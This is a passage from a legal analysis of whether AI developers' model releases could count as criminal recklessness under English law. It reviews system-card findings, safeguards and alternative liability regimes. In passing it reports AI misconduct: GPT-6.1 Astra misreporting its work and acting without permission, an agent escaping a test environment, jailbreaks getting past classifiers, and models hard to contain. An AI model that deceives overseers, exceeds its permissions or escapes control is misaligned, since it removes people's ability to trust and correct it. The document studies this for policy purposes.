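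OpenAI has also published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack and an independent one. Both date from after the attack, so at most they are second-hand evidence of what the company knew beforehand. They would be much stronger evidence if a similar attack happened again, because a manager who had read them could hardly deny knowing that agents can escape from a test.

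## Actual release decisions measured against the test

Investigators and litigants obtain internal records slowly, if at all, but developers publish a good deal about their own releases in system cards. These give enough information to apply the two limbs of *R v G* to a release, though the analysis relies on the company's own account.

A company that has found a dangerous capability, or cannot rule one out, can withhold the model, restrict it to chosen users, release it generally with safeguards, or release it with a known gap, meaning a specific weakness that the company has noticed and left open. The table sorts eight decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic into these four categories. In 2025 both companies reported only that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. None of the eight decisions has led to a criminal charge, and evidence that supports one limb of the test does not establish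 recklessness on its own.

| Decision | What the company had found | Who could use the model | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off | ChatGPT users, until OpenAI withdrew it | None, because OpenAI had not identified a danger |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might give substantial help with biological weapons | The public | Released with safeguards |
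| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Might help novices to cause severe biological harm | ChatGPT subscribers | Released with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | Selected partners | Restricted |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Could carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own | The public | Released; a watchdog alleges a gap in the published assessment |
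| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception, and more acting without permission | Not released | Withheld |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 | The public | Released with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Could help with cyberattacks or dangerous weapons | Vetted organisations | Restricted |

The first four decisions came before section 250 took effect in June 2026, so prosecutors would normally need the awareness of a directing mind.

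### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these concerns but decided to launch it. It later called this decision "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

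Admitting a mistake in hindsight does not show that anyone foresaw harm at the time. A tester who finds a chatbot's tone odd has not necessarily thought that somebody might get hurt, so on this account the awareness limb probably fails. The better lead for an investigator is OpenAI's remark that staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If someone said in those discussions that a more flattering model might encourage a suicidal user, and a person who heard this approved the update knowing that it was more flattering, that person would have foreseen a risk of injury. Discussions about users finding the praise irritating would not show such foresight. Only internal records could show which risks the staff discussed.

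OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. That omission might have mattered under *Caldwell*, but it is not enough to establish recklessness under *R v G*.

OpenAI acted quickly once it saw the problem. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and the next day began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A developer that learns of a danger after launch can hardly do much better. OpenAI also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block future launches, even when it could not measure them precisely. Anyone at OpenAI who knows of that promise would find it harder to say that such problems had never seemed important.

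### Claude Opus 4

The closest real counterpart to the invented case is a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, each had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the first group an average score of 25% and the second 63%. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

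Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 had multiplied the score by 2.53. The company had decided that anything up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times would mean significant additional risk. The result was below the lower threshold, which corresponded to a score of 70%, but the measured score of 63% had a margin of 13 points either way. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the threshold to rule the capability out.

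No model could have reached the upper threshold of a fivefold improvement, because the first group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only four times that. An executive told only that Opus 4 had scored well below this threshold would therefore have learned almost nothing, even though the information was accurate.

Other tests gave mixed results. The model scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a warning sign. In another test, it could not design DNA that would both assemble properly and escape the screening used by companies that sell DNA.

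The words "unable to rule out" therefore reflected these specific concerns rather than stock caution. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the risk as a novice terrorist getting help to make a far more destructive weapon. He was not certain that the model could give such help, but *R v G* does not require certainty.

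Kaplan was talking about the model's capability, but the people who approved the release were approving a model with safeguards. Anthropic had added classifiers, which are automated filters that check questions and answers as they pass, along with monitoring, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. In announcing these protections, Anthropic said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It mainly aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions, because it thought an attacker would need help with a long series of questions. It did not aim to stop narrower ones. Under a separate plan for the same standard, Anthropic let some users have the model without the classifiers' restrictions.

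Anyone who had read these documents before approving the release would struggle to deny having foreseen some risk. It would be much harder to prove that taking the risk was unreasonable, because Anthropic had applied the stronger protections before it was sure the model needed them. A prosecutor might call the narrower jailbreaks a known gap, but the company had published its reason for leaving them unaddressed.

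Anthropic did not give a failure rate in the announcement. It said only that tests suggested the classifiers could "substantially" reduce successful jailbreaks. Internal files could show the failure rate that decision-makers had on the day, how the company chose the exempt users, and whether anybody had asked for more time. They would not settle whether a written plan is a good measure of the ability to do real weapons work. Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI raised this doubt about such evaluations in general. If the plan is a poor measure, the release may have created more or less risk than Anthropic feared.

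### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological capability, a rating its framework reserves for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). But its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it thought several small improvements could together take a model past it.

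SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found the agent better than earlier models at identifying ways to do the most harm with the least effort. In a simulation, the agent also partly succeeded at evading an established control to obtain a pathogen. Seven other experts thought a beginner would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

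OpenAI published unusually detailed figures for the safeguards. On hard prompts from testers with relevant PhDs, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. Two automated monitors backed it up. The first caught 96% of biology-related content, and the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of difficult examples. If those rates applied to the same prompts and each layer failed independently, about 2.4% of attempts would get through (0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024), which is close to the 3% in the invented case. But the true rate could be quite different, because OpenAI tested the first monitor on material resembling ordinary traffic, and the model and the second monitor on deliberately difficult cases.

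The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system to test again. If testers attacked the system again and failed, that would be much better evidence of a repair than the patches alone, and internal records could show whether anyone tried this before launch.

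OpenAI also asked people with no background in biology to answer long quizzes about making anthrax and abrin, a plant poison. Unlike Anthropic's trial, this one left the safeguards on, so it came closer to measuring the residual risk. The average anthrax score was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it, and the average abrin score was 44.7% without it and 50.5% with it. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the agent might still have helped a little. An executive who read these results could honestly have believed that the safeguards were working, though not that they were perfect.

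OpenAI acknowledged a risk that somebody would discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It judged the risk "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks are hard to find, the company bans people who look for them, and it could fix those that became public. That comes close to conceding the first limb, awareness of the risk, and arguing on the second that the risk was reasonable to take. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, made this judgment, relying on a longer confidential report. A prosecutor would want that report, and would also need to know how much of it reached whoever gave the final approval.

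The public record mostly helps OpenAI on reasonableness. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises the precautionary rating and the outside testing. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, objects that OpenAI never stated whether it had put in place the security controls that its framework requires for a "High" model. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). His remark does not harm OpenAI's position while the protections are in place, but it could do serious harm if the company later weakened them without good reason.

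### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to offer its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes how, in testing, the model had found and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners, for defensive work only, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

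Anthropic's awareness of the risk would hardly be in dispute. It wrote in the system card that the same abilities could speed up attacks if they were broadly available, and gave this as the reason for the restriction.

The restriction also makes the benefits easier to defend. The developer of a general assistant has to explain why its medical advice requires a model that can also help with pathogens. Glasswing's partners needed the dangerous capability itself, because they had to find flaws before they could repair them. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic added that such capabilities would soon spread to less careful people. Companies often use such a prediction to excuse a wide release, but here it supported giving defenders a head start.

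Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate is a good reason to help those partners, but it also shows that the company understood how serious misuse could be. Each new partner increased the risk of a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and only the vetting files could show how carefully Anthropic considered that risk.

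Anthropic's safety framework did not require any of this, and the company stated that its decision to withhold general access did not stem from the framework. If it had released the model to everyone, it might have truthfully claimed to have followed its own policy, but a jury could still have thought the release unreasonable.

The biological findings were less clear. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, and put the risk of catastrophe from such weapons at "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. It also admitted discovering oversights late in the evaluation that might have led it to underestimate the model. A person who knows that a test may have missed something is aware of more risk than the score reflects. An official called the Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for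 the final judgement about risk, so that official's emails would be an obvious place for investigators to start, although judging a risk is not necessarily the same as approving a release.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

By June 2026 Anthropic had decided it could sell a model of this class to the public after all. It launched Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations and Claude Fable 5 for general use. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as the same model with limits on what users can do. Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 9 November with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

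Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the split to the risk that people could misuse the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one hacking test, up from 61.7% for the previous version. Anthropic created a separate product because of this danger, so the people who designed the split would find it very difficult to say that misuse had not occurred to them.

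Whether the public release was reasonable depends heavily on the safeguards, because a person who gets past them may reach the same abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. A prosecutor could point out that Anthropic was already running a safer alternative. Anthropic could answer that the public version does a great deal of harmless work. On a test of scientific research, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the difference reflects tasks where the safeguards stepped in. If blocking dangerous requests lowers performance so little, there is a good case for a public version with safeguards and little reason to release one without them.

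Anthropic has changed the biology safeguards on Fable 5 so that they stop far fewer innocent requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. An investigator would want to see test results from before and after the change, which would show whether the filter became more accurate or just looser. A looser filter might also let through more dangerous requests. The investigator would also be interested in a known exception to Anthropic's monitoring safeguards. Customers must normally let Anthropic keep their Mythos data for 30 days, but some security customers who were already exempt remain so for now. The importance of this exception depends on who those customers are and how else Anthropic can detect misuse.

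### GPT-6 Astra and the missing ratings

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, which it released in early September 2026, its highest rating for cyber capability, "critical". Nolan and Forlini explain that this rating means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. Anyone who read and believed the rating was therefore aware of the capability, but the rating alone does not show how well the safeguards worked.

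The Midas Project's complaint concerns a different document, a framework OpenAI published in May under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The watchdog alleges that OpenAI assigned no tiers to GPT-6 Astra or to two earlier releases, GPT-5.6 and its preview. OpenAI replies that its older Preparedness Framework, which produced the "critical" rating, remains the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control.

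That omission is the most important one, because each tier commits OpenAI to particular precautions and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Managers who knew about the attack had a concrete reason to consider loss of control when they approved a more capable model. They may have done so and kept the paperwork private. A confidential assessment that gave a low rating for sensible reasons would help OpenAI, while a high rating that nobody acted on would put the release in the known-gap category. If there was no assessment, the prosecution would have to prove awareness some other way. Nothing public shows which of these is true, so it would be unfair to treat the gap as more than an allegation.

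### Looking for the hardest case

The hardest release to defend would be one where the developer had documented a serious capability and then provided weak safeguards or none, especially if it also published the weights, because users can train away a model's refusals. A clear public example is hard to find, perhaps partly because few developers have looked for such capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of whether its model helped people plan a biological attack. It listed none for Google DeepMind, xAI or OpenAI, whose quiz study appeared that month. It also listed none for DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, all of which have published model weights. These companies may have run other kinds of test. But a developer that never ran such a trial has no result like Anthropic's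 63% on record, which makes its awareness of the risk harder to prove under *R v G*.

Suppose a manager at an open-weight developer reads Anthropic's system card, then sees internal results showing that their own company's model matches Opus 4 in virology knowledge. The manager might well conclude that the model could give novices similar help, even if nobody at the company had tested it with novices. If the company then published the weights, it would not have the filters and account bans that supported Anthropic's defence.

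The nearest documented example is much milder. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 but without the stronger protections. In the weapons-planning trial, people who used Sonnet 4 scored 42%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic disclosed that the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. It planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

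That is a weak basis for a finding of recklessness, although a prosecutor could describe it as a known gap in the testing. The improvement was 1.7 times, far below the company's line of 2.8, and the margins of error for the two scores overlap, so some of the difference may have been chance. Other tests also put the model below the level of concern. The question would be whether anybody at the company thought the final version might be much more dangerous than the one in the trial, and said so before the release.

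### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so withholding it probably had a commercial cost.

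Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let this sort of behaviour block a launch, and it did so here.

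A jury cannot judge a release that never happened, but the decision to shelve the model could matter later. If OpenAI launched another model with equally poor results, its managers could not easily say that they had failed to understand those results, and prosecutors would ask what had changed. If the next model did much better, the same history would be evidence of care. A company may hold itself to a stricter standard than the criminal law does, so shelving a model does not prove that releasing it would have been unreasonable.

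These failures also differ from misuse because no user has to choose to do harm. *Kennedy* would therefore be less of an obstacle for prosecutors if an agent injured someone by exceeding its instructions. Prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody had foreseen an injury. A manager can know that an agent lies about finishing software and expect only customer complaints. The public statements do not show which dangers Jain's team had in mind, but its test reports might.

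### What employees reportedly believe

Axios reported in November 2026, under the headline *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

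This is weak evidence about any release so far, because the employees were talking about unreleased models. "Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Their jobs are also unclear, and an engineer's fears do not count as the company's awareness unless a senior manager shares them. A court would be wary of a journalist's summary of what unnamed people think.

If one of these models is released, an executive who has read the report could not plausibly claim that the danger had never come up, though they could still say that they had looked into the fears and sincerely rejected them. The test results behind the fears would be far more useful to a prosecutor than the fears themselves, especially if a senior manager had received the results and replied.

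Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This matters legally because running a model that might escape could fall within public nuisance, even if no customer ever uses it. Anthropic had already treated internal use of Mythos Preview as a risk. Before giving staff wide access to an early version in February 2026, it held a 24-hour review, for the first time, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. If similar reviews exist for the models Axios described, they would be better evidence of what managers foresaw than any count of worried colleagues.

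## Whether the test discourages safety testing, and the alternatives

The main objection to judging developers by their awareness is that it leaves companies that look for dangers more exposed to liability than companies that do not. Anthropic's 63% weapons-planning score for Claude Opus 4, for example, is on record only because the company chose to run the trial.

Ramakrishnan raises a similar problem about civil claims in the United States. A company that investigates its product's risks can use the investigation to show that it took care. But the results may also help claimants prove what caused their injuries and what the company knew, and that knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Lawyers have seen this for decades in litigation over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI, because regulators often push makers of other dangerous products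 to test them.

### The objection step by step

Applied to recklessness, the argument has four steps:

1. A developer is reckless only if it was aware of a risk.
2. Testing makes a developer aware of risks it would otherwise have missed, and leaves a record of that awareness.
3. A developer that tests therefore runs a greater risk of conviction than one that does not.
4. Developers care enough about this to test less.

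The law on awareness is settled, but how much a test adds to a developer's awareness depends on what the developer already knew. If its last model fell just short of a threshold and the new one is far more capable, its managers probably realise before any testing that the new model may be dangerous. That realisation may be enough for awareness, but a general belief that AI can be dangerous is not.

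Testing also does not always make conviction more likely, because a developer can act on the results. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose prosecutors bring charges only after an attack and the chances are as follows.

| Developer | Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of conviction after an attack | Yearly chance of conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no safeguards | 3% | 2% | 0.06% |
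| Tests, then adds effective safeguards | 0.15% | 10% | 0.015% |
| Tests, then releases without safeguards | 3% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Adds safeguards without testing anything | 0.3% | 5% | 0.015% |

Testing cuts a developer's risk of conviction by three quarters if it acts on the results, but multiplies the risk by 20 if it ignores them. On these figures, the law mainly discourages testing by companies that expect to ignore what they find. That is still a loss, because a bad enough result might have changed their minds.

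The last row is more troubling because a company that installs filters but never measures them is as safe from conviction as one that does the work properly, although an attack is twice as likely. The filters are some evidence that its staff had thought about the danger, but prosecutors would have no failure rate to show a jury.

There is little evidence on whether the recklessness test discourages developers from safety testing. Ramakrishnan thinks market pressure already does much to discourage companies from investigating their products. However, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. But no developer has yet been imprisoned because of its own test results, and one conviction might make lawyers at every other company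 more cautious.

### Developers that avoid testing on purpose

Suppose a lawyer advises the chief executive to cancel a biology evaluation because prosecutors could use the results. The advice makes sense only if the results might be bad, so a chief executive who follows it probably already suspects a danger, which is enough to count as awareness of the risk. The incentive to avoid evaluations therefore mainly affects people who could still be found reckless after cancelling them.

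Skipping the evaluation may still make a conviction harder. Legal privilege would probably protect the lawyer's advice, and the chief executive could say that the evaluation was too expensive. The objection that the subjective test discourages safety testing is much stronger as a complaint about evidence than about who is guilty. It is also stronger for developers that never suspected anything, because neither wilful blindness nor the rule in *Stephenson* about suppressed awareness applies to them.

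Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to avoid testing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that civil law could require companies to investigate and document risks, treat doing so as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. California and the European Union have since introduced duties to assess or report risks. These duties make it harder for a company to do nothing, but it can still choose an easy test or stop looking once it has enough for the report.

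English juries can already treat testing as evidence that a release was reasonable, but this helps a developer only if it also responded sensibly to the results.

### The old objective test

Under *Caldwell*, a developer that gave no thought to an obvious danger could have been reckless, so it would have gained much less by staying ignorant. But *Caldwell* also led to the conviction of people who could hardly have done better. In *Recklessness Re-examined*, an article from when *Caldwell* was law, Davies calls the result in *Elliott v C* "wholly unjust". The defendant, a girl with learning difficulties, was tired and said she had not known that white spirit was highly flammable. In *R v Bell*, a man drove into other vehicles in Bridlington because he believed they contained evil spirits and that God was directing him. He said he had given no thought to the risk, and the Court of Appeal upheld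 his conviction.

An executive with a staff of virologists deserves less sympathy than either of them. But the moral principle behind *R v G* protects executives too. Lord Diplock's view that failing to think about a risk can be as blameworthy as knowingly taking it is more persuasive when applied to someone whose job is to think about the risk.

*Caldwell* would also have given developers a reason to test, though not necessarily to test well. Davies argues that Lord Diplock deliberately left the gap for people who considered a risk and wrongly dismissed it. A developer whose staff believed the result could have relied on that gap after a weak evaluation as easily as after a good one.

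### Gross negligence manslaughter and R v Rose

Gross negligence manslaughter does not require awareness of the risk, so it seems an obvious way to avoid the objection. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and negligently breached it, and that the breach caused the death. They must also prove that it was reasonably foreseeable that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the conduct was "truly exceptionally bad".

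The Court of Appeal's decision in *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017) makes gross negligence manslaughter much less useful against a developer that fails to test. In 2012 Rose, an optometrist, gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test and recorded no concerns. Images of his eyes from that morning showed a swollen optic nerve, and any competent optometrist who saw them would have referred him urgently to hospital. Five months later he died of a build-up of fluid in his brain, which surgeons could have treated at any time until the day he died.

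A jury convicted Rose, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that a jury may not take into account what the defendant would have known if she had done her job properly. The risk must be clear at the time, not one that "might become apparent on further investigation". Otherwise, the court reasoned, a doctor who skipped a routine blood test could be guilty of manslaughter if the patient died of an illness that nobody had reason to suspect. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads *Rose* as requiring that the risk was obvious to the defendant, not just that it should have been.

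Skipping a capability evaluation is similar to skipping the eye examination in *Rose*. That case suggests a developer would be acquitted if neither it nor a reasonable person with the same information would have seen a serious and obvious risk of death, even if a day's testing would have revealed the danger. Gross negligence manslaughter therefore has much the same incentive problem as recklessness.

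The problem is smaller when there were warning signs. In *Winterton v R* (2018), a labourer died when a trench collapsed. The trench was about two metres deep and its vertical sides were unsupported. Andrew Winterton, the site manager, visited daily but said he had never seen it in a dangerous state. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because anybody in his position should have noticed the danger without a special investigation. It added that the jury could have found that he knew about the trench or had been wilfully blind to it.

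A colleague's knowledge does not count in the same way. In *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019), a Court of Appeal case, 15-year-old Megan Lee had ordered a takeaway online, and her friend had typed "nuts, prawns" in the comments box. The food contained peanut protein, and Megan died. The manager had seen the comment, but there was no evidence that Kuddus, the owner, who was working as a chef that night, had been made aware of it. Prosecutors argued that he had failed to set up any system for controlling allergens. Crimeline reports that the court allowed his appeal because the jury should not have treated him as knowing what only the restaurant had been told. A chief executive who never received the head of safety's warning could make the same argument.

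Gross negligence manslaughter also requires a greater risk than recklessness does. The Court of Appeal said in *R v Rudling* that a serious risk of death is not the same as "an inability to eliminate a possibility". A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may be aware of a risk under *R v G*, but that statement alone would not prove gross negligence.

In June 2026 the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* proposed keeping this approach to foreseeability and creating a separate category of reckless manslaughter for people who were aware of a risk of death or serious injury and unreasonably took it. The Commission regards the two as broadly equal in culpability, which is some evidence against the view that only conscious risk-taking deserves serious punishment.

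Under the proposed wording, a jury would judge defendants charged with reckless manslaughter on the circumstances as they "knew or believed them to be" (Law Commission). That could help a chief executive who sincerely believed a risk estimate that was far too low. In *Reform of the law of homicide*, Summers (2026) does not expect final recommendations until 2028.

### Corporate manslaughter

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 avoids *Rose* by judging how an organisation managed its activities. According to the CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter*, prosecutors need not prove that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, or that anybody was reckless. They must prove that the organisation grossly breached a duty of care, that the breach caused the death, and that failings by senior management were a substantial part of the breach. They can combine the failings of several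 people, which they cannot do for recklessness.

A jury may also consider a previous near miss, cost cutting, or a failure to follow the company's own procedures. A developer that skipped an evaluation required by its own safety framework would therefore give prosecutors useful evidence, even though it learned nothing about the model. This is a much better answer than gross negligence manslaughter to the objection that the Cunningham test discourages safety testing.

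The offence applies only after somebody has died, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer owed the victim a duty of care and caused the death, which is difficult when an attacker freely chose to misuse the model. The penalty is a fine, normally between £180,000 and £20 million, which may do little to deter a large developer. The court can also order the developer to fix the problem or publicise the conviction, but no individual can be guilty of the offence.

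### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a researcher on AI liability, proposed a new corporate offence in August 2026, shortly before Florida's attorney general called for new criminal penalties for AI companies. The prosecution would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover an agent that escaped during testing. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

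Slabe modelled this on the English offence of failing to prevent fraud, under which a large organisation must prove on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures. The developer usually has most of the evidence about its safeguards, which is a good argument for making it produce that evidence. A company that had never tested its model would find it very hard to prove that it had been careful, whereas in a recklessness trial the lack of test results makes the prosecution's case harder to prove.

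But the reversed burden means that a jury that thought a company's precautions were as likely to be reasonable as not could still convict it. Slabe accepts that this is in substance a negligence offence. Anyone who believes that serious punishment requires a guilty mind will object, though the objection is weaker when the defendant is a company, which cannot be imprisoned.

The draft is also unclear about misuse. The prosecution must prove that the system's conduct caused the harm, but the defence refers to precautions against "materially assisting or encouraging" harm. If a model explains how to make a poison and a user kills somebody with it, a court following *Kennedy* might decide that the user alone caused the death. Parliament would need to say whether assistance is enough for liability.

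### Treating the system's conduct as the company's

Mihailis Diamantis, who criticised American law for applying one doctrine of knowledge to every corporation, would change whose conduct counts as the company's. As Slabe describes the proposal, the law would treat an AI system somewhat like an employee. If a company controlled and benefited from the system, the system's acts would count as the company's own. Courts would infer the necessary state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

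This would let prosecutors use existing crimes against a company whose agent broke into a hospital's network, even if no manager knew about it. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt, and that a pattern might be hard and expensive to prove. The proposal also fits poorly with *R v G*, because 40 break-ins by a system would show what it tends to do, but not that anything or anyone was aware of a risk to patients.

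### Strict liability

A strict liability offence requires no fault. A developer could not escape conviction by staying ignorant, and prosecutors would not need its emails to prove what it knew. But a developer that had done everything right would also be convicted, and Slabe argues that this would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. The offence might also discourage careful companies from doing useful work. The Law Commission takes a related view of homicide, proposing that a strict liability offence should never be the basis for a manslaughter conviction.

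Slabe is more willing to accept strict liability for narrow regulatory breaches, such as releasing a model without a required audit. Such an offence would directly address the incentive to avoid testing, because skipping the audit would itself be the crime. The penalty could be modest, with long sentences reserved for people who knew of a danger and unreasonably went ahead.

Under strict liability in civil law, a developer would pay for the harm it causes regardless of fault. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for this approach, comparing frontier AI development to keeping wild animals. It is easier to justify than a crime that requires no fault, because its main purpose is compensation. Ramakrishnan thinks it would only partly solve the problem of hidden evidence, since proof of a company's knowledge could still increase the damages. A developer might also prefer to publish its model's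 weights, because victims would find it harder to trace an attack to a model that anyone can run privately.

He also worries about harms larger than a company can pay for. In his example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can spend $10 million on safety and leave a 1% risk, $50 million for 0.5%, or $200 million for 0.1%. Under strict liability the most it can lose is $5 billion, so its expected losses are $50 million, $25 million and $5 million. Adding the cost of the precautions gives totals of $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so the $10 million option, which leaves the highest risk, is the cheapest for the company.

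Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive because a company that takes enough care pays no damages. On his figures, this works if the courts accept the middle option as enough care, which would then cost $50 million in total. If they required the safest option, which would cost $200 million, the company would still do better financially by spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy. The prospect of prison does not depend on how much a company can pay, which is a reason to keep a criminal offence for individuals alongside any civil rule.

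### Four developers compared

The table shows whether each of four developers would be liable if they all released equally dangerous models and people in England died as a result. To isolate the question of fault, it assumes that a suitable offence exists, that a senior manager approved each release, and that the courts accept any necessary duty of care and causal link.

| Standard | Tested and mitigated | Tested and released regardless | Suspected danger and cancelled the test | Never considered it |
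|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective recklessness | Unlikely | Likely | Likely, but hard to prove | No |
| Old objective test | Uncertain | Likely | Likely | Uncertain |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | Unlikely | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Corporate manslaughter | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Uncertain |
| Slabe's offence | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Diamantis's proposal | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
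| Strict liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under subjective recklessness, the developer that mitigated the danger probably knew that some risk remained, so its defence depends on the jury finding the release reasonable. The developer that released regardless could still argue that the benefits justified the risk. The developer that cancelled its test would find that argument harder to make, because it had passed up an easy precaution.

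Under the old objective test, the developer that mitigated would fall into the gap if its staff believed that only a negligible risk was left. If they recognised a greater risk, it would be in the same position as the defendant in *Shimmen*. The developer that never considered the danger would be reckless only if the risk was obvious to an ordinary prudent person, who would not have a virologist's knowledge. In *Stephen Malcolm*, a case Davies describes, the court refused to give this imaginary person the defendant's age and intelligence. A court might equally have refused to give them an AI company's expertise. The same doubt applies in part to the two "likely" entries in that row.

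The developer that released its model despite the test results might be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter if its agent had repeatedly shut down simulated hospital equipment. A modest improvement on a proxy task might not show a serious and obvious risk of death. The developer that cancelled its test would resemble the defendant in Rose if it was only vaguely uneasy, and the defendant in Winterton if an expert had warned that the model could kill people. The developer that never considered the danger would normally be closer to Rose, unless the signs were so plain that anyone in its position would have noticed them.

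Corporate manslaughter might cover a developer that never considered the danger, depending largely on what other developers were doing. Failing to run a test that every competitor runs could fall far below what a jury expects. But the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison credited only Anthropic with a weapons-planning trial, so omitting one might not have been a gross failure at that time.

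Under Slabe's offence, the careful developer would have to prove that it had taken care, and it might fail if its records were poor. The other three would struggle to prove that they had taken reasonable precautions, although a company that had never considered the danger might still have installed good general safeguards.

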